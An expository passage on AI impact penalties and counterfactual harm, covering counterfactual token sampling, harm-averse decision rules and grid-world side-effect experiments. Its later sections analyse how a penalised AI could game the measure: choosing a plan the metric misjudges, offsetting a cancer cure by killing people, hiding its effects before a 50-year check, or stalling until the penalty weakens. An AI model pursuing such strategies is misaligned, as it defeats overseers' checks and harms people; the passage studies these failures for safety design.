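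The programmers must reserve a random number for each event, so that the weather on day 3, for example, uses the same number in both runs. Starting both runs from the same random seed is not enough. Suppose that the generator produces 0.3, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9, and that a simulated storm occurs on any day whose number is below 0.5. Without the AI, storms occur on days 1 and 4. If the AI's output uses up the first number, perhaps to name a file, each later number is used a day earlier. The only storm in the first four days then occurs on day 3, so the AI appears to have changed the weather.

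Designers can test much of the setup by running the same branch twice. If the results differ, something outside the saved state affected them. The cause may be a clock, an internet connection, or parallel processors that add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

Replay fails once people or the outside world take part. A saved state contains the agent's files and the program's memory, but not the memory of a customer who read the agent's email on Monday. If the designers restore the files on Tuesday and run the other branch, the customer still remembers the email, and prices and news have changed. The designers could play back the customer's recorded replies, but only up to the point where the two branches send different messages. After that, the recorded replies are to emails that the second branch never sent. The designers would have to simulate the customer, and the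 result would depend on their model of how the customer decides. In the real world, they can only reverse the agent's actions, which may leave traces or cause new damage.

### Holding a language model's randomness fixed

Many AI agents and simulated customers are language models, which have their own source of randomness. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a separate program called a sampler uses these probabilities to pick one at random. To replay such a system with a different input, the designers need to know what the sampler would have picked from the probabilities that input produces.

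*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes a sampler that can estimate how an individual output would have differed if part of the text had been changed. For each candidate token, the sampler draws a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total. The sampler also saves the state of the random number generator at every step, so the researchers can change part of the text and regenerate the rest with the same random numbers.

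In one test, Chatzi and colleagues changed a single token in answers to 2,000 questions, twice for each answer. The text that followed stayed closer to the original when they reused the original random numbers than when they drew fresh ones. In another test, they had two small language models generate census records, then changed the sex of each fictional person. With one model, men and women had the same median income in the original records. Comparing those medians would have missed that changing the sex left most of the men with the same or a lower income, and most of the women with the same or a higher one.

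Different samplers can produce the same probabilities and still disagree about what would have happened. Suppose that a model names a colour. In the original context, the probabilities are 0.50 for red, 0.25 for green and 0.25 for blue. In the changed context, they are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. A classical sampler lays the colours end to end along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the colour at a random point. Keep the random numbers fixed, and consider the runs in which the model originally named green:

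| Sampler | Colour in the changed context |
|---|---|
| Line in the order red, green, blue | always blue |
| Line in the order green, red, blue | always green |
| Gumbel sampler | green in 80% of runs, blue in 20% |

All three samplers produce exactly the required probabilities in both contexts, so no amount of output from the model would distinguish them. With the line, the answer depends on the arbitrary order of the colours.

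Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, prefer the Gumbel sampler partly because it satisfies counterfactual stability, which extends monotonicity to more than two options. A different token can replace the original only if its probability has risen by a larger factor than the original's. In the colour example, green can change to blue but never to red. They also show that if a choice among more than two options is made by adding independent noise from the same distribution to fixed scores and taking the highest result, only Gumbel noise gives the probabilities that language models use. But this result assumes that the choice is made that way, and other samplers also satisfy counterfactual stability. Chatzi and colleagues caution that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

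Designers who run the model themselves can look up which sampler it uses and save its random numbers. Replaying them then shows what that program would have written. When nobody saved the random numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues infer which values could have produced the observed text and draw from those. This gives a range of possible texts, which still depends on the assumed sampler. If the language model stands in for a person, the person may have nothing that corresponds to the sampler.

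Holding the randomness fixed for each token can also fail to preserve the meaning of an action. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion, option 2 would have been to face the animal. A token-level method makes the agent more likely to face the lion because it chose option 2 with the bear, even though that choice was cautious.

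Their alternative works on the meaning of the action. It classifies the original choice as cautious, infers how cautious the agent would be in the new scene, and then draws an action that fits, using the model's own probabilities for that scene. This requires only samples from the model, not access to its internals. Pona and colleagues report that the resulting actions match the originals in meaning better than token-level ones do. They designed the method to achieve this, so the result is weak evidence that the agent would have acted this way.

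Pona and colleagues also prove that, averaged over the unobserved randomness in how actions acquire their meaning, their counterfactuals reproduce the model's ordinary probabilities in the new scene. This is a reasonable requirement, but readers cannot use those probabilities to check whether the method pairs the two scenes correctly. Pona and colleagues describe the inferred outcome as that of a group of actions with the same meaning, rather than of an individual action. Somebody also has to choose the groups, and sorting the same actions by kindness instead of bravery could give a different answer.

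## Should the penalty follow average effects or individual harm?

A penalty on average effects lets one town's gain offset another's loss. A penalty on individual harm doesn't, but calculating it requires the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0), which a random switch never reveals. The choice therefore depends partly on values and partly on what designers can find out.

### Worse off than one would have been

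On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a statistical measure. Its first example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent but kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction.

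| Type of patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survives with or without treatment | 50% | 40% |
| Survives only with treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Survives only without it | 0% | 10% |
| Dies either way | 20% | 10% |
| Total surviving with treatment | 80% | 80% |

Any measure that uses only survival rates must rate the treatments equally. Richens and colleagues call such measures factual, because they depend only on what happened, not why. They argue that doctors prefer Treatment 1 because everyone who dies after receiving it would have died anyway, and that no factual measure can express this preference.

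Their own measure compares each outcome with what a chosen default action would have produced. If larger values of Y are better and the default is the undone branch, then

expected harm = E[max(0, Y(0) − Y(1))],

expected benefit = E[max(0, Y(1) − Y(0))].

The average effect equals the benefit minus the harm, so an agent that maximises averages will accept any amount of extra harm if the extra benefit is even slightly larger. A harm-averse agent subtracts λ times the harm from its expected utility, so it requires at least 1 + λ units of benefit for each unit of harm.

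Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. In another example from the paper, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to twenty, cancel the investment, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises variance won't make the trade, whatever weight it gives variance, because the trade leaves her exposed to market risk. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade if λ is above about 12. With a smaller λ, it multiplies her stake by twenty.

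Richens and colleagues assume that the agent knows the complete causal model, including the functions that produce each outcome and the distribution of the noise. They also assume that no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. In the example, the figure of 10 per cent harmed by Treatment 2 also depends on the assumption that allergy is unrelated to the ability to survive untreated. The survival rates alone are consistent with harm of anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent for either treatment. Doctors can tell the treatments apart only because they know more than the survival rates, such as what an allergic death looks like.

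### Harm compared with what?

The measure also needs a default action, and the choice of default can change whether an action counts as harmful. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she has harmed him compared with giving him the clubs, but not compared with leaving him alone. Richens and colleagues take leaving him alone as the default, unless Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid. They describe a rival definition by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, which considers every available action. Under that definition even Treatment 1 causes harm, because some patients who die after it would have survived with Treatment 2.

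The undone branch gives a reduced-impact AI a fixed default, but doing nothing then never counts as harm. An AI in charge of flood gates could leave them shut during a storm without penalty.

A fixed default doesn't solve the problem of retries either. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs just before Eve would have. Bob would have lost them anyway, so Alice's total harm is zero, just as an AI's measured impact shrinks when its replacement would have done the same damage. Richens and colleagues respond by measuring harm along selected causal paths. They hold Eve's behaviour fixed at what she actually did, which was not to steal, so Alice's theft counts in full.

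But choosing which harm to count needs a moral judgement. In one case from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal model, yet Richens and colleagues want to count the direct harm in the first and the total harm in the second. Designers would have to make the same kind of choice for an AI.

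### A lower dose of aripiprazole

To test harm aversion on a practical problem, Richens and colleagues used a published meta-analysis of randomised trials of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Their model predicts a patient's improvement on a standard symptom scale from the daily dose a, in milligrams:

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε.

For doses up to 30 mg, the curve f(a) is [a³ − 1.5 × max(0, a − 10)³]/900. The coefficient θ₁ has mean 0.937 and variance 0.03, while θ₂ has mean −1.156 and variance 0.10. The negative θ₂ makes the benefit level off and then fall as the dose rises. The last term, ε, is the variation that the dose doesn't explain. The default is no drug.

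The best dose on average is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, which Richens and colleagues consider appropriate for medicine, the chosen dose falls to 17.3 mg. They report that a dose below 19.3 mg can cut expected harm by 90 per cent while giving up only 2 per cent of the average improvement. Giving up 0.2 per cent of the improvement is enough to halve the harm.

These percentages sound dramatic, but the harm is tiny to begin with. In the model, the drug's effect on a patient has a normal distribution with some mean m and standard deviation s. The expected harm is then

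s × φ(m/s) − m × [1 − Φ(m/s)],

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. At 19.3 mg, m is 10.4 points and s is 3.95, which gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Only about 0.4 per cent of patients would do worse than without the drug.

The result also depends on an assumption about pairing. Richens and colleagues let ε be the same for a patient with and without the drug, so it cancels when they compare the two. Suppose instead that ε is independent in the two branches, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a figure invented for illustration:

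| | 19.3 mg | 17.3 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| Expected harm if ε is the same in both branches | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Expected harm if ε is independent | 2.07 | 2.05 |

If ε is the same in both branches, the lower dose removes almost four fifths of the harm. If ε is independent between branches, the lower dose removes about 1 per cent of a much larger harm. A trial would produce the same distribution of results at each dose in either case. These figures also need caution because random coefficients in a meta-analysis usually describe differences between trials. This calculation treats them as differences between patients, which may be larger.

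### When conditions change

Richens and colleagues prove that training an AI on feedback that penalises harmful-looking choices cannot replace counterfactuals in all conditions. They call an action strictly harmful if another available action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Their theorem covers any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. It assumes a default action and two others, with no action's worst outcome better than another's best. Conditions can then change so that maximising the objective leads to a strictly harmful action, even if the AI retrains after the change.

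An example shows the main idea of the proof. Half of all patients survive without treatment, and 80 per cent survive with either of two drugs. In one world, the first drug kills 10 per cent of patients who would otherwise have lived, and the second kills none. In another, the drugs' effects are swapped. Survival rates are the same in both worlds, so a factual objective must rank the drugs in the same order in both. If it prefers one drug, that drug is the harmful one in one of the worlds. If it ranks them equally, it gives the AI no reason to avoid the harmful drug in either world.

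Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent with their harm penalty never takes a strictly harmful action in any world. This holds only because they assume that the agent has the correct causal model for each world. If it had to learn from trials, it would see the same survival rates in both worlds and could do no better than an agent with a factual objective. The theorem therefore supports giving an AI causal knowledge from other sources where that knowledge exists, but it doesn't show how an AI could get that knowledge from the outcomes of its own actions.

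### Deciding before the outcome exists

In *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals*, published in 2000, the statistician Philip Dawid argued that choosing a treatment doesn't require counterfactuals. A doctor chooses before any outcome occurs, so she needs to know only how likely each outcome is under each treatment and how good or bad it would be. She doesn't need to know how a patient's outcome under one treatment relates to the same patient's outcome under the other. Dawid accepted that counterfactuals matter in determining what caused an outcome that has already occurred, but warned that the answer may stay ambiguous even with unlimited data.

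Mueller and Pearl took the opposite side in *Personalized decision making* (2023). In their main example, a trial finds that 49 per cent of patients survive with a drug and 21 per cent without it, among men and women alike. A second data set covers patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Of these, 70 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women survived.

Combining the two data sets identifies the individual effects in this case. Men's survival rate is 21 points higher when they choose freely than when they are assigned the drug, so at least 21 per cent of men must survive only without it. Only 21 per cent survive without it, so the drug kills exactly 21 per cent of men and saves 49 per cent. Among women, the drug can save only those who took it and survived or who declined it and died. These groups make up 28 per cent of women, which equals the average effect, so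 the drug kills none of them. Mueller and Pearl conclude that doctors should take this difference between men and women into account, although the trial found the same average effect for both.

Dawid and Stephen Senn replied the same year in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, calling the approach dangerously misguided. If the doctor knows only a patient's sex, the drug raises the chance of survival from 21 to 49 per cent for both men and women. Refusing it to a man because it kills some men would lower his chance of survival.

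The average rule can still use the second data set, by treating "let the patient decide" as a third option. Under that option, 70 per cent of men survive, which is more than if all of them took the drug. Only 40 per cent of women survive, so they do better if all of them take it. Men and women therefore need different policies because of a difference in average outcomes that anyone can observe. This comparison assumes, as Mueller and Pearl's calculation does, that the patients in the two data sets come from the same population.

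In *Perspective on "Harm" in Personalized Medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud distinguish several definitions of harm and argue that the choice among them has practical consequences for treatment decisions. Dawid's argument doesn't refute the view that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. But acting on that view requires evidence about who would have lived, and survival rates seldom provide it.

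### Two plans for the river gates

The two rules can recommend different plans. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 towns flood in a year without an AI. Under Plan A, the disciples spare 50 of these towns and flood no others. Under Plan B, they spare 150 but flood 80 that would have stayed dry. Take λ = 1, so that each newly flooded town counts twice:

| | Towns flooded | Spared | Newly flooded | Average rule: spared − new | Harm-averse rule: spared − 2 × new |
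|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A | 250 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Plan B | 230 | 150 | 80 | 70 | −10 |

The average rule selects Plan B. The harm-averse rule selects Plan A whenever λ exceeds 0.25, and 20 more towns flood as a result. People in the 80 towns may consider this a fair trade-off, but someone who doesn't yet know which town they will live in has reason to prefer Plan B.

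A trial would reveal only the totals of 300, 250 and 230. Those totals would be the same if Plan A spared 130 towns and flooded 80 new ones, while Plan B spared 70 and flooded none. The harm-averse scores would then be −30 for Plan A and 70 for Plan B, so the rule would switch to favoring Plan B even though the data had not changed.

### Assuming the worst

Designers who can't identify the harm could penalise the largest harm consistent with the records. This needs no assumption about pairing and never understates the harm. For the river gates, every flood under a plan might be in a town that would have stayed dry, so the worst case is 250 newly flooded towns for Plan A and 230 for Plan B. With λ = 1, the plans score 50 − 250 = −200 and 70 − 230 = −160, so doing nothing ranks highest with a score of 0.

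For a yes/no outcome, the worst-case penalty ranks active plans in the same order as the average rule if designers compare only the totals. The largest possible harm is min(p₁, 1 − p₀), which never falls as the flood rate p₁ rises, so a plan with fewer floods does at least as well on both parts of the score. The penalty's only effect is to make every active plan less attractive compared with doing nothing. With λ = 1 and 300 floods in the undone branch, the AI would act only if a plan brought the number below 150.

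A penalty on the worst-case share of cases changed applies even to a completely idle AI, because the records rarely rule out hidden effects that cancel out. With a long list of variables, this share is the same for every plan, so the penalty does not help the AI choose between plans.

The smallest possible harm can be more useful if designers have recorded the right characteristics of each town. Suppose that half the towns are upstream and half downstream, with 150 floods in each half if there is no AI. Plan A lowers both numbers to 125. Plan B prevents all the upstream floods but raises the downstream number to 230, so it must flood at least 80 downstream towns that would have stayed dry. With a penalty on this minimum and λ = 1, Plan B again scores −10. Plan A's minimum is zero, so it keeps its score of 50. The designers can detect the swap this way without assuming anything about pairing,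 but they would miss harm to some towns that is offset by benefits to others in the same half.

### Charging for losses the AI can foresee

A penalty on every individual change, or on every individual harm, would be large for almost any plan because of chaotic disturbances. But a penalty on the average number of storms can be too small. An AI could deliberately divert a hurricane from a rich town to a poor one without changing that average.

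The smallest possible harm suggests a penalty between these two. For each town, the AI forecasts the probability of disaster with its output let through and with its output erased. It counts any increase, ignores any decrease, and adds the increases up:

sum of foreseeable losses = sum over towns of max(0, P(disaster | X = 1) − P(disaster | X = 0)).

| What the AI does | Change in the expected number of disasters | Sum of foreseeable losses | Expected individual harm |
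|---|---|---|---|
| Diverts a hurricane between towns it can't predict | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Diverts a hurricane from one known town to another | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Destroys one of 1,000 cities at random | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

This sum leaves out the chaotic storm but counts the deliberate swap and the random attack. It requires only the two separate forecasts that Armstrong's penalty already uses. A trial can check the sum within recorded groups, but not the forecast for a particular town in a particular year.

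It has two drawbacks. An AI can divert a hurricane without penalty if it avoids finding out where the hurricane will go. Designers also have to say which direction of change is worse for each variable. This is easy for hurricanes but harder for the circus tickets on Armstrong's list, and a penalty on change was meant to make such judgements unnecessary.

### Limiting harm from a decision aid

In a narrow enough task, designers can sometimes keep harm below a limit. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that help experts classify things, as when a doctor identifies a skin condition. The expert must choose from a short list of labels that the system provides. This can raise average accuracy, but the list sometimes leaves out the right answer. The system then causes harm if the expert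 would have been right without it.

Their measure is based on which of the experts' unaided answers the system would have made worse, so designers can estimate the harm before deployment. Straitouri and colleagues point out that the version used by Richens and colleagues can be estimated only once the system is in use, when it might already be doing damage.

They offer two assumptions about lists that contain the right answer. The stronger one is that an expert who succeeds with a longer list would also have succeeded with a shorter one. A list can then do harm only by leaving out the right answer, so the harm can be identified, but no experiment can verify the assumption. The weaker one is that experts succeed at least as often, on average, with a shorter list. An experiment can test this assumption, but it gives only a range for the harm.

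Suppose that experts working alone classify 80 of 100 images correctly, and that the system's list omits the right label for 5 images, 2 of which the experts had classified correctly. Under the stronger assumption, the system spoils exactly those 2 answers. Working alone, the experts misclassified 17 of the other 95 images. Under the weaker assumption, they misclassify at most 17 of those 95 with the system, so it spoils at most 17 more correct answers, for a total between 2 and 19. A designer who allows harm in 5 per cent of cases could approve the system under the stronger assumption but not under the weaker one.

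Straitouri and colleagues then adjust how readily the system adds labels to its lists, so that the average harm stays below a limit the designer chooses. Using predictions from two studies with human participants, they find a trade-off between accuracy and harm. As with the river gates, the system with the best average results may not spoil the fewest good answers.

### What the AI believes about its own harm

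An AI could calculate a harm penalty from its own model of the world, as Armstrong's AI does with its forecasts. Observers would want to know whether its estimate was honest and accurate. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much observers could learn by watching what the AI does and what follows. They assume that the AI maximises expected utility according to a causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the setting where people observe the AI. Even under these assumptions, many models fit the same behaviour, and they can imply different amounts of harm.

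Their theorem gives limits on the AI's estimate for a yes/no outcome, but the printed formula is for a different quantity, the probability that both the decision and the default would succeed. A simple case exposes the error. If both always succeed, neither can harm anyone, yet the printed lower limit is 1. The proof itself correctly describes harm as the probability that the default would succeed and the decision would fail. If s₁ is the success rate with the decision and s₀ the rate with the default, the limits should be

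max(0, s₀ − s₁) ≤ estimated harm ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s₁).

If a treatment raises survival from 50 to 80 per cent, the AI may believe that it kills nobody or that it kills as many as 20 per cent of all patients, who would otherwise have lived. The printed formula would give 30 to 50 per cent, which is impossible, since only 20 per cent of treated patients die. The correction doesn't affect Bellot and colleagues' broader conclusion that behaviour reveals the AI's estimate only approximately.

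An average penalty is easier to audit, because designers can compare the AI's two forecasts with the results of a trial. With a harm penalty, an AI could report any value between the limits and no trial would contradict it. Its choices might provide some evidence, since an AI that penalised harm would refuse plans it believed to be harmful even when their average results were good. But an observer would still have to work out whether the AI refused because it expected a lot of harm or because it gave a heavy weight to a small amount.

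## How does an AI behave when it is penalised for its measured effect?

A trial measures the effect of outputs that an AI has already chosen, but penalising the AI for that effect changes which outputs it chooses. A capable planner will look for outputs with a high u and a small R, and some outputs may have a small R only because the measure is faulty.

Suppose the AI can choose among 10,000 plans, and R is accurate for all but one, which does enormous damage but has an R near zero. Auditors who test 100 plans at random have a 1 per cent chance of finding the exception. An AI that compares all 10,000 will always find it, and will choose it if it is even slightly better for the task. Randomising the switch doesn't prevent this. The switch still gives the correct average effect on every recorded outcome, but the AI can pick a plan whose damage falls on other outcomes, at other times, or in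 both branches.

### Cancelling side effects

An AI's incentive to cancel its side effects with nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky predicted it would, depends on how it computes the penalty. With separate forecasts, an unpredictable hurricane adds nothing to R, and building a fleet of weather machines would only raise it, but with direct estimation the AI would benefit from forcing every storm back onto the track the storm would otherwise have taken.

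*Low impact* lists similar incentives to stabilise the world. An AI might spread across galaxies to keep everything close to its expected state, or alter its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing. It might also install a weather-control system during its first task so that its later tasks do not disturb the weather.

Separate forecasts don't remove the incentive when a side effect is predictable. In another example from *Low impact*, an AI cures cancer and then takes steps to keep the annual number of deaths constant. Take the region where about 10,000 people die each year, with a standard deviation of 100. Suppose that a cure would save 2,000 of them, that R is the total variation distance for the number of deaths, and that μ is 10:

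| Plan | Expected deaths | u | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure cancer | 8,000 | 1 | about 1 | about −9 |
| Cure cancer and kill 2,000 other people | 10,000 | 1 | about 0 | about 1 |

The AI kills 2,000 people, and a trial would correctly show no average effect on the number of deaths. If the designers add causes of death to the list of variables, R becomes large for the killings and stays large for the cure, so the AI does nothing. If they exempt deaths altogether, the AI is not penalised for the killings.

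*Low impact* also considers exempting every consequence of a successful task from the penalty. If the task is to paint cars pink, this would exempt the owners' surprise, but also the damage done by a pink paint made of self-replicating machines. Another rule would exempt only the consequences that most ways of doing the task share. That rule might still penalise the damage from the machines, but it sets the wrong standard for shutting down a nuclear plant, where people want an AI to take more care than usual to prevent a release of radioactivity.

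The sum of foreseeable losses from the last section handles the cancer cure better. It includes the higher risk of death for people without cancer but not the lower risk for patients. The penalty is 0 for the plain cure and nearly 2,000 for the plan with killings. A trial could check this if somebody recorded who had cancer before the switch acted.

*Low impact* also suggests using an impact measure more modestly, to sort a plan's effects by size and ask the operators about the largest. They could then approve the fall in deaths and veto the killings. However, an AI that plans across several tasks would have a reason to influence which effects the operators approve and which tasks they give it next.

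### Forty-nine years of freedom

The AI can also exploit the date of the comparison. In *Reduced impact AI*, the penalty depends on S, a slightly blurred record of every particle's position and velocity 50 years after the AI starts. An idealised version of the AI's probability module examines S for signs that the AI ever ran. With B for the background knowledge, the penalty is

E[P(S | X = 1, B) / P(S | X = 0, B)].

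Let p and q be the probabilities of a particular future with and without the AI. If the AI averages over the futures it expects while it is running, the penalty equals

sum of p²/q = 1 + sum of (p − q)²/q.

The penalty's smallest value is therefore 1, which it reaches only when the two forecasts are identical. But a small q in the denominator can make it very large. If a plan raises the probability of some bizarre event from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻¹², that event alone adds about a million to the penalty, although it will almost certainly never happen. *Low impact* describes Yudkowsky's alarm at seeing a penalty with this kind of denominator on a whiteboard. An agent with such a penalty would have devoted all its effort to extremely unlikely events.

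A reader of *Reduced impact AI* raised a different problem. The AI could do as it liked for 49 years and spend the last year restoring the world to the state expected without it. Armstrong replied that the AI would have to put all the materials back, recreate half a century of art and engineering, and make new people with false memories of a long past. Light that had already left the Earth would carry evidence of what had happened, and if the AI surrounded the solar system with mirrors to catch that light, it would then have to hide the mirrors.

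The argument from light is the strongest part of this reply. By the time of the check, light from the AI's first year will be at least 49 light years away, and nothing sent later can overtake it. The rest of the reply is somewhat weaker than it sounds. Because the penalty compares probabilities, the AI wouldn't have to recreate the exact world that would have existed without it, only one that was about as likely to exist without it.

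The reader then suggested that the AI could first hide the Earth by letting the comet break up into a dense cloud of dust around it, so that the AI would have to restore only what was under the cloud. Both sides agreed that a longer comparison would help, such as one covering every moment between 50 and 60 years. The obvious remedy for the 49 years is to start comparing an hour after the AI starts, when people are due to wipe its memory and shake up the room it occupied. Armstrong wanted the long delay because even a harmless AI leaves traces in its room that take time to fade, and an early check may penalise them. But a late check doesn't count what people suffered in the meantime.

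The same weakness can arise without a distant date. Naiff and Goel describe a 2022 proposal by Charlie Griffin and colleagues to penalise each change in the world's distance from its baseline. Without discounting, these changes add up over a whole run to the final distance. An agent that moves the world 5 units away from the baseline and then moves it back receives penalties of +5 and −5, which sum to zero.

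### A harmless program as the standard

Every computer leaves some physical trace when it runs, so a penalty on detectability needs a tolerance. *Reduced impact in practice* (Armstrong, 2014) describes one that Armstrong developed with Yudkowsky. Two computers run in similar shielded rooms. One contains an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and the other contains run-e, a program that calculates digits of the number e until somebody deletes it. The same kind of random event determines whether the AI starts and whether run-e starts.

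A hypothetical superintelligence then examines random data about the universe 50 years later. The AI counts as reduced-impact if the superintelligence would need as much data to reach odds of 90 to 1 on whether the AI ran as it would for run-e. These odds are likelihood ratios, so the test still works if the two computers had different chances of starting.

Armstrong pointed out how the AI could pass this test. It could take over the universe, find out whether run-e ran, and broadcast the answer everywhere alongside its paperclips. Both programs would then be equally easy to detect. He suggested counting evidence about run-e only if it isn't also evidence about the AI, but said this needed more thought.

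Another repair would be to compute run-e's detectability on the assumption that the AI is off. Suppose the superintelligence would then need a trillion observations to detect run-e. The broadcast might reduce the number needed to ten for both programs, but the AI would still fail, because the standard would remain a trillion.

### Finding a safe value of μ

A short calculation shows when lowering μ would make an AI switch directly from doing nothing to acting dangerously, as Armstrong and Levinstein feared. Suppose a safe plan has task utility u₁ and penalty R₁, a dangerous plan has larger values u₂ and R₂, and doing nothing scores 0.

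- The AI prefers the safe plan to doing nothing when μ < u₁/R₁.
- It prefers the dangerous plan to the safe one when μ < (u₂ − u₁)/(R₂ − R₁).

The AI chooses the safe plan only between these two values, and there is a gap between them only if u₁/R₁ > u₂/R₂. The safe plan must therefore achieve more of the task per unit of penalty than the dangerous one.

Take the two paperclip plans again, and suppose that news of an AI doing anything at all adds a fixed amount c to the penalty of both, and that R has no upper limit:

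| c | Values of μ for which the AI works from stock |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0113 to 990 |
| 1 | 0.0113 to 0.989 |
| 10 | 0.0113 to 0.0990 |
| 50 | 0.0113 to 0.0198 |
| 100 | none |

With c = 50, designers who halve μ at each step could skip the safe range. With c = 100, the AI does nothing until μ falls below about 0.0099, and then it seizes the county's electricity.

Designers may also fail to notice that they have left the safe range. Naiff and Goel point out that the AI may know about long-term effects that people can't foresee.

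Lowering μ gradually also gives the AI a reason to wait. A reader of *Reduced impact AI* compared this to a bargaining game in which the AI refuses to act until the designers offer it a weaker penalty. In the original paperclip example, lowering μ from 10 to 0.001 raises the AI's best score from 0.98 to 0.9990. An AI that cares only about its final score will therefore wait if it is more than about 98.1 per cent sure that the designers will lower μ that far. A reply to this reader proposed a variant of the method in *Acausal trade barriers*. That might stop an AI from making sacrifices for its successors, but it wouldn't obviously stop a single AI from waiting for its own penalty to weaken.

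Measuring impact in units of some harmless act could make μ easier to choose. *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019) describes a tentative proposal by Alexander Turner for doing this. The designers build a device that makes one paperclip when it receives a signal, and use the penalty for sending the signal as the unit. The AI could cheat by making that paperclip more disruptive, which would increase the unit, just as it could make run-e easier to detect. Turner therefore adds a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the AI expects to increase the unit.

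### The vase on the conveyor belt

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested several penalties in grid worlds, simulations in which an agent moves between a few squares. These tests are small by today's standards, but they make it easy to see which part of a penalty causes which behaviour.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate the choice of baseline from the measure of deviation. At each step, the agent's total reward is

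r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and d is the deviation. The factor β does the same job as μ.

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' worlds, an agent earns 50 points for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalised at every later step for having an intact vase. It can collect its 50 points and then stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt. They call this offsetting, and it has the same cause as the killings that kept the number of deaths constant.

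*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids this problem with a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, given everything the agent has already done. Once the vase is off the belt, it would stay off if the agent did nothing, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

Some effects take longer than one step to appear. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the new baseline already includes the broken vase. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates what would follow if the agent did nothing further, once with the latest action and once without it.

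Even with rollouts, the agent may have no reason to clean up after itself. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open a door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. If the baseline starts at the beginning of the task instead, the vase stays intact in the baseline, and the agent has a reason to close the door.

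Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but a welcome one. Naiff and Goel suggest that an incentive to reverse recent changes may be useful, but reversing old ones can do harm because people have since made decisions that depend on them.

### Which states remain within reach?

A simple measure of deviation asks how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Its weakness is that any irreversible action gets the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one. Relative reachability compares the states that the agent could still reach:

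d(s; s′) = (1/number of states) × sum over states x of max(0, A(s′; x) − A(s; x)).

Here A(s; x) is the expected value of γᴺ under the best plan for reaching x from s, where γ is a discount factor and N is the number of steps taken to reach x. When γ = 1, A(s; x) is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching x from s.

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) consider a world with two vases, each either broken or intact, which gives four states. Breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2. The same formula gives 3/4 for breaking both. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases.

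In their experiments, the agents trained for 10,000 episodes, and a hidden score showed whether each agent had behaved as the designers wanted. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. Averages over 20 runs for discounted relative reachability were:

| World | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Never-acted baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: leave a person's meal on the belt | 0.8 | 0 | high | high |
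| Vase: rescue it and leave it alone | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Box: don't push it into a corner | 0 | high | high | high |

In the first two worlds, the wrong baseline made the agent behave far worse than it did with no penalty. With the starting-state baseline, for instance, the agent took the sushi off the belt because eating it is irreversible. The stepwise baseline's success is encouraging, but it depended on information that designers of a real system don't have. For each penalty in each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score, which shows which behaviour is safe.

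### Penalising changes in the agent's abilities

Turner and colleagues measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from function i if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that function as well as possible. If ∅ means doing nothing, the agent's reward is

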